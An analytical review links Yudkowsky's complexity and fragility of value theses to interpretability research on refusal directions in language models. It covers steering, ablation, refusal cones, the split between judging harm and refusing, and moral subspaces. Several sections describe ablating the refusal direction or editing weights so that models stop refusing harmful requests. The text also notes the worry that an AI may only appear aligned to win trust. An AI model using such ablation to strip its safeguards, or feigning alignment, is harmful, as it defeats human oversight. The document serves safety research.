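# What single-direction control of harm behavior implies for the fragility-of-value argument

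## Complex and fragile values, and directions inside a language model

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), developed the fragility-of-value argument in essays from 2007 onward. He argued that human values have many parts and no short formula generates them, so a powerful AI that had most of the parts but lacked one could still produce a future with almost nothing in it worth having. Research on language models, the programs behind chatbots, bears on this argument because it has found that very little inside a model can control whether it refuses harmful requests. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reported the first such result. Since refusing a harmful request seems close to a moral judgment, this may mean that values are simpler than Yudkowsky supposed, or it may mean that the direction controls something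 other than values.

### Complexity of value

Complexity of value is a thesis about description length. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A million alternating zeros and ones have very low complexity because one line of code prints them, while a million coin flips almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list. *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013), Yudkowsky's summary of MIRI's basic views, applies this measure to idealized human preferences and holds that they need a long program. Idealized preferences are what people would want after thinking everything through. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), also by Yudkowsky, grants that some finite message would cover every judgment a person would make, and denies only that the message is small.

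The essay describes an imaginary device, the Outcome Pump, which brings about whatever outcome its user specifies by any physically possible route. The user's mother is trapped in a burning building, so the user specifies that she should end up as far as possible from its center. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the sky. If the user forbids explosions, she falls from a second-story window and breaks her neck. Forbidding one route leaves the others open, because the user also cares about the mother's life, health and state of mind and, to a lesser degree, the family dog, and the wish mentioned none of them.

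In *Complexity of value*, a later encyclopedia-style article, Yudkowsky supports the thesis with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people in many cultures value for their own sake, including consciousness, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and novelty. He argues against shortening the list by treating freedom as merely a means to happiness. An agent that cares only about happiness and has little influence may well give people some extra freedom, since that makes them a bit happier. If it had much more power, it could produce more happiness by holding brains at maximum happiness, and it would no longer have a reason to provide freedom.

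Yudkowsky also makes a counting argument. Most strings of 1,000 bytes have no shorter description, and he writes that fewer than 1 in 1,024 can be compressed even to 990 bytes. (The true share is far smaller, about 1 in 2^80, because ten bytes are eighty bits.) This gives only limited support to the claim that human values are complex, because the argument applies to strings drawn at random. Evolution and culture produced human values, and a regular process can produce regular results. Yudkowsky grants that no single demonstration rules out every proposed simplification. A better reason to expect complexity, given in the LessWrong wiki's *Complexity of value*, is that natural selection turned its pressures into separate psychological drives. Those drives now operate independently of the purposes they once served, so there is little reason to expect them to reduce to one another.

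The thesis concerns only an AI whose makers must write out its goals in full, without letting it learn anything more from humans. In a comment on Arbital's version of *Complexity of value*, Yudkowsky explains that the thesis doesn't rule out indirect solutions, such as an AI that learns human values from labeled examples and asks about the ambiguous ones. This matters for language models because they have already learned from an enormous amount of human writing. Their makers could therefore need to add much less information for a model to pick out human values than they would need to describe those values from scratch.

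The thesis also allows that an AI could understand human values. In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the top of *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* to correct the impression that it denied this. He wrote that the essay is about how much it takes to make an AI *want* the right things, and that a superintelligence would have no trouble predicting what humans want. A chatbot could therefore answer every ethics question well without contradicting the thesis.

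### Fragility of value

Fragility of value concerns how much of the value is achieved if an AI's makers get most of the description right. The 2013 summary uses the analogy of a telephone number, where dialing nine of Yudkowsky's ten digits correctly does not reach someone 90 percent similar to him. The encyclopedia article gives the same idea in bytes. If fully specifying a worthwhile life takes 1,000 bytes, an AI with 950 of them may create none of the value, rather than 95 percent of it.

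The telephone number also shows why complexity and fragility need separate treatment. Its ten digits are a very short description, yet one wrong digit ruins it. A digital photograph takes up millions of bytes and stays recognizable even with one pixel in twenty scrambled. So the amount of room that values take up in a model would not show whether near misses are harmless or fatal. Yudkowsky's 2013 summary lists complexity and fragility as two theses, while his encyclopedia article makes fragility one of three propositions that together imply complexity. The 2013 arrangement is more useful because evidence can count against one thesis without counting against the other.

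The best-known illustration comes from Yudkowsky's January 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, which describes a mind with every human value except boredom, the dislike of doing the same thing over and over. This mind finds the single best experience and replays it until the end of time. In the 2013 version, an alien species feels boredom much more weakly than humans do, and uses most of its computing power on one peak experience with slightly different pixel colors.

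Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent mind would not necessarily tire of this. According to the theory of exploration and exploitation, an efficient agent tries new options only while doing so is likely to turn up something better, then sticks with the best it has found. Evolution gave humans a peculiar desire for a steady supply of novelty for its own sake. That desire is also finely detailed. *In Praise of Boredom* points out that you would not want to get bored with breathing, though the motions stay the same for decades.

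The 2009 essay has two further cases. One mind values the feelings of discovery and love but does not care whether there is a real discovery or a real lover, and ends up living inside its own experience machine. Another values everything except subjective experience, and makes real discoveries with nobody to enjoy them (Yudkowsky is not sure that this one is possible). He writes that more than one single omission would destroy nearly all value, but that not every omission would. Thought experiments can't settle how many omissions would do so, or how likely a training process is to produce one. The cases also remove a whole value or greatly weaken it. A small error spread across many values is a different kind of mistake, and we can't infer from the boredom story how much value it would destroy.

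The argument depends on the agent being powerful enough to get what it wants. A person with no sense of boredom, but with a job and a family, would live much as the neighbors do and perhaps eat the same lunch every day. The missing value becomes a problem when the agent has more options. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote to accompany their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applies this to present systems. Acting nicely 95 percent of the time does not make an AI 95 percent nice, because it could be doing so for many reasons that would no longer hold once it could reshape the world.

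Yudkowsky and Soares do not predict the boredom future, because they think engineers skilled enough to instill every value except novelty would almost surely be able to hold the AI back until they had finished. They also concede that nobody has to list every human desire, since a goal that points at humans and what they are trying to do would be enough in principle. But they doubt that today's training methods, which they regard as coarse and indirect, could instill such a goal. The natural place to look for evidence on this is inside a trained model.

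### Directions, steering and ablation

A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, usually several thousand, called the activation. These numbers can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Texts that share a property often have activations shifted in the same direction, so that direction can represent the property. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, traces the idea from word arithmetic, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a point near "queen", to later directions for concepts such as honesty and for personality traits.

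A direction is a unit vector, which is a list of numbers whose squares add up to 1. The direction's reading is how far an activation lies along it, calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. In a toy model whose activations have only three numbers, the activation (3, 1, 2) and the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) give a reading of 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 2 × 0 = 2.6.

Researchers intervene on a reading in two main ways. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the formulas, with x for the activation and r for the direction. Steering replaces x with x + αr, where the number α sets the strength. Ablation replaces x with x − (x · r)r, which subtracts exactly as much of the direction as the activation contains. In the toy model:

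| | Activation | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | (3, 1, 2) | 2.6 |
| After ablation | (1.44, −1.08, 2) | 0 |
| After adding twice the direction | (4.2, 2.6, 2) | 4.6 |

The third number stays at 2 throughout because the direction has no component there. Similarly, ablating one direction in a real model leaves thousands of perpendicular directions unchanged at that layer. Steering adds the same amount for every text, and its strength can be negative. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) uses positive values to push a model toward a trait, negative values to push it away, and zero as the baseline. Neither ablation nor steering changes the model's weights, the stored numbers that training adjusts, which is why *VSPO* (2026) describes steering as a lightweight alternative to further training.

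Researchers compare two directions using cosine similarity, which for unit vectors is the same multiply-and-add. The directions (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.8, 0.6, 0) score 0.96, so they nearly coincide. The directions (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.8, −0.6, 0) score 0, so they are perpendicular. Opposite directions score −1. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016 in absolute value, so a score of 0.2 is good evidence that two directions have something in common, though they are far from identical.

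The usual way to find a direction is to run the model on two contrasting sets of text, average the activations over each set, and subtract one average from the other. If the averages in the toy model are (4, 5, 1) and (1, 1, 1), the difference is (3, 4, 0). Its length is 5, and dividing by 5 gives (0.6, 0.8, 0), the direction in the example above. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* notes that the length is also informative, because it measures how far apart the two averages are.

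The recipe leaves open which tokens and layers to use, and how to choose among the resulting directions. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) averages over either the last few tokens of the prompt or the model's entire written reasoning, and repeats the subtraction at a range of layers. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* computes one candidate for each combination of layer and token position, so 32 layers and five positions would give 160 candidates. It then tests how well each candidate stops refusal when ablated and produces refusal when added, while changing the model's other behavior as little as possible. Because the direction is selected for how well it controls refusal, it may not be how the model itself stores a concept.

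The direction also depends on which sets of examples are contrasted. One study of "the refusal direction" contrasts harmful with harmless instructions, while another contrasts cases where the model refused with cases where it did not. Any other systematic difference between the two sets, such as topic or tone, will also affect the result. Instead of using averages, *EmoRSS* (2026) trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell refusal from compliance, and takes the direction from the classifier's weights. But a probe can pick up a difference that the model never uses. Steering and ablation can test for this by changing the model and showing whether its behavior changes too. Even so, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* treats its own interventions as tests of whether a direction is relevant, and does not claim that they establish the causal route.

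### Refusing, judging and valuing

Declining a request is something a model does in its output. Judging a request harmful is an internal classification, which may or may not lead the model to decline. Valuing an outcome means ranking it against other ways the world could be, and this ranking shows in what an agent brings about when it has the choice.

A model can have one of these without the others. It may decline a harmless request, which researchers call over-refusal; *EmoRSS* addresses a form of this triggered by emotion in the request. It may also class a request as harmful and comply anyway. And a model could get every refusal and every judgment right and still have no preference between a varied future and one experience replayed forever, because no user's request ever involved that choice. Sets of harmful and harmless instructions do not differ in whether the future contains novelty,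 so subtracting their average activations cannot be expected to recover a preference about it.

The refusal experiments measure declining and judging, while Yudkowsky's theses concern valuing. *Persona Vectors in Games* comes a little closer to valuing. Besides a trait's reading and a second model's rating of how strongly the text expresses the trait, it records what the model chose, such as how many dollars it shared in the Dictator Game, where one player alone decides how to split a sum. This is a choice between outcomes, but a tiny one, and far from what a system would do with the power to reshape the world. Drawing a conclusion about values from single-direction control of refusal requires a further premise, and the two main candidates support opposite conclusions.

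On the compact-values reading, a model that has learned from human writing already contains a good representation of what people care about, and the single direction shows that little is needed to connect that representation to behavior. The values may be as complex as Yudkowsky thought, but the pointer, the extra information needed to pick them out inside the model, is short. It should then be easy to train the model toward them.

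On the approval-proxy reading, training has given the model a rough internal proxy for what human raters would approve of, and the direction is simple because the proxy is simple. Yudkowsky similarly warns in his encyclopedia article that an AI that gives good moral answers beyond its training has more likely found the strategy "say what makes the programmers trust you" than any simple core of morality. If this reading is right, the experiments measured the simplicity of the proxy, and human values could still be as complex and fragile as the fragility-of-value argument claims.

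## How many directions control refusal

The claim that one direction controls refusal rests on two tests. A direction is sufficient if adding it makes a model refuse harmless requests, and necessary if removing it makes the model stop refusing harmful ones. In 2024, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* reported a direction that passed both tests in each of 13 open chat models, which came from five families and had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters.

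"Necessary" here means only that refusal fails without this direction; it might also fail without some other one. The paper describes its result as an existence proof and acknowledges that the direction's meaning is unclear, since it could represent "harm" or "danger" as easily as refusal. Later studies have mostly confirmed that a single direction can control refusal, but they have also found many others that can.

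### Cones of directions

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched seven models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families for more directions that control refusal. They used an optimization method instead of subtracting averages, and found regions in which every direction controls refusal. Each region is a cone, made up of every combination of a few perpendicular directions with weights of zero or more. Two directions give a quarter of a plane and three give a wedge like the corner of a room, and both shapes contain infinitely many directions. The weights can't be negative because a negative amount of a refusal direction pushes the model toward answering.

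All seven models had cones of up to five dimensions. Wollschläger and colleagues sampled 256 directions from each cone, and more of the samples had little effect in the higher-dimensional cones. In small models, this decline began at fewer dimensions. Among four Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, the larger ones supported cones of more dimensions. A plausible explanation is that larger models have more room for them, since an activation has 5,120 numbers in the largest model and 1,536 in the smallest. If so, the trend is poor evidence that larger models have a more complex idea of what to refuse.

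A cone can also arise from a simple rule. Suppose a toy model refuses whenever the first two numbers of its activation add up to more than 10, and a harmful request produces 6 and 6. Setting either number to zero leaves a total of 6, so the model answers. A harmless request produces 1 and 1, and adding 10 to either number makes the model refuse. Both directions, and every direction between them, pass both tests, even though refusal depends only on the sum of the two numbers. A five-dimensional cone therefore doesn't show that refusal depends on five separate considerations.

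The perpendicular directions in a cone would be better evidence of separate considerations if they worked independently. They seem to within one layer, where ablating a direction leaves those perpendicular to it unchanged. But later layers compute their output from the whole activation. If a later layer writes along direction B in proportion to the activation's component along direction A, then removing A also weakens B. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction perpendicular to the usual one and saw, on 128 harmful instructions, that ablating either direction weakened the other in later layers.

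They therefore defined a stricter property, representational independence. Two directions have it if ablating one leaves the other just as strongly present in the activations at every layer considered. Several directions met this standard and still influenced refusal much more than a random direction would, although each new one tended to be weaker than the last. Their effects also added up, which suggests that they belong to different mechanisms. This is consistent with a single decision, since several mechanisms can contribute to one total, as the two numbers do in the toy model. The search may have missed other mechanisms because it used the same target responses for every direction.

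### Eleven kinds of refusal

Chatbots also decline requests that have nothing to do with harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compared 11 kinds of refusal in three models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. Six concern safety or content policy, including hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Two cover requests the model cannot fulfill, including those that treat it as a human with a body and a past. Two cover requests too incomplete or ambiguous to answer, and the last is over-refusal.

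The study computed a direction for each kind from 32 prompts of that kind and 32 benign ones. Typical cosine similarities between the directions were 0.4 to 0.6, with a wide spread on either side. These are some of the values for Gemma-2-9B:

| Kinds of refusal compared | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Hate speech and help with crimes | 0.92 |
| Hate speech and treating the model as human | 0.42 |
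| General safety and treating the model as human | 0.23 |
| General safety and incomplete requests | 0.13 |
| Over-refusal and incomplete requests | −0.06 |

Sampling noise does not explain these gaps, because when the researchers drew fresh prompts of the same kind, the new direction matched the old one with an average similarity above 0.95. Subject matter does not explain them well either, because each kind of refusal drew on many topics. The researchers also rewrote prompts to keep the topic but change the likely reason for refusing, then rebuilt the direction. In one of six tests, the intended reason rose from 6 to 26 of 50 responses. Three tests showed small shifts and two showed none, so the evidence that directions track the reason for refusing is suggestive at best.

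Although the directions differ, steering along any of them produced nearly the same trade-off between proper refusal and over-refusal. At the highest strength this is almost bound to happen. Gemma then refused more than nine in ten prompts of both sorts, whichever direction the researchers used. Lower strengths are more informative:

| Gemma-2-9B steered along the direction for | Strength | Refused, of prompts it should refuse | Refused, of benign prompts |
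|---|---|---|---|
| Treating the model as human | 30 | 95% | 38% |
| Treating the model as human | 60 | 100% | 66% |
| Help with crimes | 30 | 98% | 66% |
| Help with crimes | 60 | 100% | 100% |

The two directions move the model along much the same curve, but at equal strength the crime direction moves it clearly further. The crime direction at strength 30 gives almost the same pair of rates as the other direction at strength 60. Geometry may explain part of this, because a step along one direction is also half a step along any direction whose cosine similarity with it is 0.5.

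The wording of the refusals differed more. One prompt asked how to steal money from an old lady. Steered along the direction for requests that treat the model as human, the model answered that an AI is not capable of stealing. Steered along the direction for incomplete requests, it replied that it couldn't understand the question. Over 25 prompts per direction, Gemma cited its own limits in all of its refusals under the first direction and treated the request as unclear in 76 percent of its refusals under the second. The pattern was looser in Llama and Qwen, which still gave safety reasons more often than any other under the first direction. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) adds support by splitting Gemma-2-9B's refusal direction into components that match categories of request and affect the vocabulary of the refusal.

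Ablation gave a less uniform result than steering. With the safety direction removed, Gemma still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the prompts of the four non-safety kinds. It had refused all of these prompts before ablation, so the safety direction must have contributed to many of the refusals, while something else sustained the rest. Refusal rates for Llama and Qwen varied more, from 11% to 49%, and are harder to interpret because the researchers chose prompts that Gemma refused.

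*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* uses sparse autoencoders to explain both results. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, and each feature has its own direction. The dictionary for Gemma has 16,384 features per layer. For each of 11 kinds of refusal, the researchers listed the 1,000 features most specific to refused prompts. Depending on the layer, between 878 and 893 features appeared on all 11 lists, and the researchers call these the shared core. The remaining features belong to particular styles or domains, such as requests to transcribe audio or to write harassing messages.

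On this account, each refusal direction is a different mixture of the same core features and some specialized ones. Steering along any of these directions strengthens the core features, so the model refuses, and the specialized features shape how it refuses. Directions built from just ten refusal features had much the same effect as the original ones, while those built from randomly chosen features had much less. The overlap between the lists is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the 11 kinds shared one set of benign comparison prompts, which by itself would make their lists more alike.

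Some features in the core seem to change meaning between datasets. One responds to requests for hateful or defamatory messages in the combined data, but to requests for unsupported media in the data on model limitations. This suggests that the core has more to do with refusing than with any idea of harm, which would fit the evidence that models encode harmfulness separately from refusal.

### Control dimension and representational dimension

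The control dimension of a behavior is the number of independent directions needed to switch it on or off. Its representational dimension is the number needed to describe how activations differ across all cases of that behavior. In the toy model that adds two numbers, the control dimension is one because a single direction is enough to change the decision. The representational dimension is two if harmful requests vary in how much they contribute to each number.

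Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) measured the control dimension directly in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, where they call it "steering dimensionality". It is the smallest number of directions beyond which adding more brings little improvement in either producing or suppressing refusal. For refusals of harmful requests in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, that number was one. Different extraction methods gave distinct directions that worked about equally well.

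Wang and colleagues also tested refusals unrelated to safety by instructing the model to turn down every request and then asking, for example, how nuclear fission differs from fusion. Ablating even five directions did not reliably control these refusals. It was ineffective in Llama, and in Qwen it changed the refusals but also made the text less coherent. Directions taken from harmful requests did little to suppress the instructed refusals. The single direction therefore does not control everything that looks like a refusal, even within one model. But the directions for harmful requests came from harmful and harmless prompts, while those for instructed refusals came from the text of refusing and agreeing responses. The second method may have captured the wording of refusals and missed their cause, so the failure of five directions does not prove that control requires more than five.

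*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) examined how Llama-3.1-8B represents refusal, including wrongful refusals of legitimate tasks that involve sensitive text, such as judging the sentiment of the sentence "How to kill a person?" It found that one direction captures the refusal of harmful requests across tasks. Wrongful refusals had a different direction for each task, and their average direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.41 with the one for harmful requests. Accounting for 80 percent of the variation also took more dimensions for wrongful refusals than for proper ones.

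*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) gives a further, mathematical reason why success at control is a poor guide to representation. For small changes, the effect of steering on a model's output is approximately Jv, where v is the vector added to the activation and J is a matrix of how strongly each output score responds to each number in the activation. Some vectors w have no effect on the output, so Jw = 0. Then J(v + w) = Jv, so v + w steers as well as v. In the toy model, adding 4 to both numbers has the same effect as adding 8 to the first, because the total rises by 8 either way. Someone who saw only the model's decisions could not tell which vector matched its internal representation.

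Venkatesh and Kurapath tested this on five traits, including politeness and truthfulness but not refusal. Adding random perpendicular vectors to a steering vector changed the measured trait by an average of 0.12 standard deviations in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.13 in Qwen2.5-3B, which is negligible by convention. They also compared vectors from two extraction methods. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors had a cosine similarity of −0.54, so they pointed in largely opposite directions, yet their effects differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. This last result is somewhat suspect, because the effects would also differ little if both vectors barely affected sentiment. The mathematical point still holds, at least for small changes.

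The number of directions needed to control refusal also depends on where in the model one intervenes. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026) tested the refusal direction of Qwen2.5-72B at several depths. Adding it a quarter or half of the way through the layers produced no refusals of harmless prompts at any strength, while adding it three quarters of the way through could make the model refuse all of them. Some models may have no such direction. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that no single direction governs refusal in GPT-OSS-20B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, and describes refusal there as distributed. All the models in these studies are open, and most are small, so it is uncertain whether the largest current systems are more like Qwen or GPT-OSS in this respect.

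The phrase "single direction" refers to the control dimension of refusing harmful requests. The cones and the 11 kinds of refusal suggest that the representational dimension is higher. A low control dimension is less surprising than it may sound, because refusing is close to a yes-or-no outcome, and for any one prompt some direction must raise the probability of refusal fastest. The experiments added the finding that in many models the same direction works for nearly all harmful prompts. This could be true whether a model understands in detail what makes requests harmful or relies on a few crude cues.

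## Refusing a request and judging it harmful

The refusal direction could represent either the harm in a request or the decision to decline it. The two are hard to tell apart because chatbots mostly decline what they judge harmful. A good test needs a situation in which a chatbot would use different words to judge a request harmful than to refuse it.

### The reply-inversion test

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, devised such a test for Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. They began with the fixed template tokens that follow the user's instruction in a chat prompt and mark the end of the user's turn. When they deleted these tokens, the models refused significantly fewer harmful instructions. Refusal therefore seems to form at the template tokens, after the model has processed the whole instruction.

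Zhao and colleagues compared activations at the last token of the instruction with those at the last template token. Harmful instructions that a model accepted lay closer to other harmful instructions at the first position, but closer to other accepted instructions at the second. The same pattern held for harmless instructions that the model refused. The earlier position thus seems to represent harmfulness and the later one refusal, though they acknowledge that the model may simply have misjudged these instructions.

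They then took one direction from each position. The harmfulness direction is the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless instructions at the last instruction token, while the refusal direction comes from the last template token. In Llama 2 the two have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Adding either one makes a model refuse harmless requests, so counting refusals can't show whether a direction made the model judge a request harmful or only made it refuse.

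The reply-inversion test gets around this by changing the question. The prompt describes a request and asks whether it could cause harm, and the model must answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it could not. For a harmful request, the right answer is now a word of agreement. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the results with two requests:

| Request described | Steering | Answer |
|---|---|---|
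| Making a cake | None | No |
| Making a cake | Toward harmfulness | Certainly |
| Making a cake | Toward refusal | No |
| Making a bomb | None | Certainly |
| Making a bomb | Away from harmfulness | No |
| Making a bomb | Toward refusal | No |

The last row shows that the refusal direction does not represent harm. If it did, adding it to the bomb question should have reinforced "Certainly", but it produced "No". The same row also undermines the usual interpretation of the cake result, that the model kept its "No" because its judgment had not changed. If the refusal direction produces "No" whatever the model thinks, we can't infer the model's judgment from that answer.

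A commenter on the paper's LessWrong summary raised a related objection, that answering "No" to a question is different from declining to answer it. The researchers accepted that the refusal direction may work in a shallow way, by drawing out words the model has learned to use in refusals. They expected mixed results if the question did not specify the two answers. Neutral answers such as "A" and "B" would better test whether the refusal direction leaves the model's judgment of harm unchanged. The objection does not apply to the harmfulness direction, which makes the model refuse ordinary requests but answer "Certainly" in this test. A preference for particular words would not explain both results.

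Orion Reblitz-Richardson tried the test on newer models in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*. Steering along the harmfulness direction reversed 33 percent of replies in Qwen2.5-14B and, at first, 23 percent in Llama-3.1-8B. The Llama result then failed a control that compared the harmfulness direction with random directions at equal strength. There, the harmfulness direction reversed no replies and pushed them toward "safe". The claim that this direction controls judgment therefore has good support in some models but may not hold in all of them.

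Zhao and colleagues found that retraining a model to accept harmful instructions left its internal harm signal largely unchanged, which is further evidence that refusing a request is separate from judging it harmful. When they used the signal as a detector on harmful prompts that had persuaded Qwen2 to comply, it was right 75 percent of the time, compared with 17.8 percent for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports that in a multilingual model, the change in activations that accompanies a refusal has a cosine similarity of at most 0.10 with the direction for harm at every layer. This helps explain how the model can detect harm in several languages and still refuse less reliably in some of them.

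### Different kinds of harm

Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions can vary between risk categories, while refusal directions are more consistent. This fits the earlier results for Gemma, where the refusal directions for hate speech and for help with crimes were nearly the same. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* did find some differences by category in Gemma, however. If the pattern is general, a model can have one refusal direction even when its judgment of harm has several dimensions, and counting refusal directions would understate how many distinctions it makes about harm.

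Studies disagree about how much harmfulness directions vary. In the exploratory report *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, Maruyama and Pace tracked seven categories of harm across 39 training checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B. The categories' directions had much in common but never merged. The direction for violence stayed close to the general harm direction, while the one for privacy violations stayed furthest from it.

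In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They computed directions for 55 categories of harm in Llama-3.1-8B, from racial hate to employment scams, and found that a single direction accounted for at least 95 percent of their combined variation in all but one layer. However, they used only ten prompts per category and a baseline of ten harmless prompts. Any general difference between the harmful and harmless datasets, such as style, would make all 55 directions alike. Removing the dominant direction did not make the model more compliant, as the share of safe responses to harmful prompts was 89 percent before and 91 percent after.

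Maruyama and Pace show how serious this kind of contamination can be. They scored each direction by the chance that a random harmful prompt has a higher reading than a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. Scores were already about 0.9 near the start of training, when the model had learned almost nothing. When a language model reworded the test prompts, these early scores fell to between 0.6 and 0.8. By the end of training, the directions scored well even on the reworded prompts, so the finished model seems to represent more than vocabulary. Still, some of the variation between harmfulness directions probably reflects topic and wording.

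### Moral knowledge before and after post-training

Harm is only one part of what people care about. Reblitz-Richardson studied how refusal relates to a model's wider moral knowledge, using OLMo-3-7B, whose developer, Ai2, releases copies saved during training. With these copies, researchers can separate what the model learned in pretraining, where it learns to predict text, from what it learned in post-training, which turns it into a chatbot.

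The study computed a direction from each of three datasets by contrasting moral with neutral text. The datasets contain descriptions of actions, fables and everyday moral judgments. In a typical moral example, a woman returns the extra change that a cashier gave her by mistake, while in the neutral version she only counts the change. The three directions are independent, so the moral subspace they span has rank 3.

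This rank is weak evidence of how complex the model's moral knowledge is, because three datasets can supply at most three directions. Reblitz-Richardson also tried keeping enough directions to cover 90 percent of the variation between paired moral and neutral texts. That took 385 directions, and the resulting space was so broad that even random directions lay mostly inside it. The smaller subspace is useful for detecting moral content, but its size partly reflects how Reblitz-Richardson chose to construct it.

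The moral subspace formed early in pretraining. After 1,000 steps, its cosine similarity to the subspace at the end of pretraining was already 0.869, and the similarity later rose to 0.999. The first stage of post-training rotated the subspace by about 40 degrees (a similarity of 0.757), and later stages hardly moved it. At every stage, a simple classifier could tell moral from neutral text without error.

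The refusal direction, by contrast, seems to come mostly from post-training. Contrasting harmful with harmless requests in the pretrained model gives a precursor of it, but the precursor's cosine similarity to the finished direction is only 0.155. That is about twice what the study's chance baseline allows, so the precursor is weak but real. The similarity did not increase over the last part of pretraining.

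Reblitz-Richardson exaggerates the contrast by setting 0.999 against 0.155, because the first number comes from comparing states within pretraining and the second from comparing the model before and after post-training. The before-and-after figure for the moral subspace is 0.757, still far above 0.155. The 0.155 may also be low because the study measured both refusal directions at a template token, where a model with little experience of chat may not yet compute much of use.

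Evidence from other models supports the claim that moral knowledge comes from pretraining. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) examined seven pretrained models and their chat versions. They used moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. All seven pretrained models had a separate direction for each foundation, though the weakest direction distinguished moral from conventional matters only slightly better than chance. Post-training strengthened some directions and weakened others. Steering along the directions shifted the models' answers to a moral questionnaire, roughly in proportion to the steering strength in 68 of 70 cases. Even by this rough measure, the models' moral knowledge covers more than harm.

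If moral knowledge and refusal are separate, removing the refusal direction should leave moral judgment intact. Reblitz-Richardson tested this in three models by editing their weights so that the models could no longer write along that direction. The judgment test had 48 forced-choice scenarios.

| Model | Harmful requests refused, before and after | Moral judgments correct, before and after |
|---|---|---|
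| OLMo-3-7B | 58% → 0% | 75% → 79% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% → 0% | 88% → 81% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% → 48% | 75% → 60% |

Removing the refusal direction changed judgment in OLMo and Qwen no more than removing a random direction can. Llama, by contrast, kept about half of its refusals and lost a good deal of its moral judgment, while removing random directions had almost no effect on its judgment. Llama's refusal direction therefore carries some moral content.

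### Swapping parts of the moral subspace

Removing a direction shows what a model can do without it, but not what the refusal decision normally depends on. Reblitz-Richardson addressed this with a swap test on 42 pairs of matched requests. In one pair, the first request is for help embezzling an employer's funds and the second is for help managing them honestly.

The test runs the model on both requests and copies activations from one run into the other. The full effect is the resulting change in the reading of the refusal direction. The test then copies only the part of the activations that lies along a few moral directions. If copying the full activations lowers the refusal reading by 10 and copying only the moral part lowers it by 2.4, the moral directions account for 24 percent of the effect. The same procedure works for moral judgment, using a direction that separates approving from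 disapproving answers. For this test the study ranked moral directions by how much they vary between moral and neutral text, and used up to 16 of them.

| Moral directions swapped | Share of the full effect on judgment | Share of the full effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3% |
| 3 | 46% | 27% |
| 8 | 59% | 22% |
| 16 | 66% | 24% |

As the swap included more moral directions, the effect on judgment grew to two-thirds of the full effect, but the effect on refusal leveled off after three directions. Swapping the harmfulness direction alone produced 33 percent of the full effect on refusal, so including a wider range of moral content added nothing. Random directions had almost no effect. About three-quarters of what drove refusal lay outside the 16 moral directions.

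Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo depends on a perception of harm and does not use most of the model's moral knowledge. The evidence for the second claim is stronger than for the first. If the harmfulness direction accounts for only a third of the effect, the study leaves the other two-thirds unexplained. The remainder may come from aspects of harm that a single direction misses, or from topic and wording, which always differ somewhat between matched requests.

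The sample is also small. The estimated gap between judgment and refusal is 21 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −7 to 39, so the gap could be zero. Reblitz-Richardson estimates that it would take about 140 pairs to settle whether it is. The evidence for the leveling off is somewhat stronger, because it appeared both in the original 23 pairs and in 19 new ones, and the interval for refusal at 16 directions (13 to 41 percent) is well below the 66 percent for judgment.

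OLMo is an awkward model for this purpose because it refuses so few requests. On requests ranging from setting a monthly budget to laundering criminal proceeds, it refused only about 17 percent of the worst ones. Its behavior in general also had little to do with whether it understood a request's moral content. It complied with borderline requests 77 percent of the time when it understood this content and 73 percent when it did not.

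A second experiment on OLMo suggests that judgment and refusal are not fully independent. Ablating the judgment direction at one layer raised the refusal rate on 100 harmful requests from 62 to 74 percent, while ablating random directions changed nothing. Ablating the refusal direction at the same layer, without editing the weights, turned 33 acceptances into refusals and 17 refusals into acceptances, and hardly changed judgment accuracy. Whether removing the refusal direction switches off refusal in OLMo therefore depends on how it is removed.

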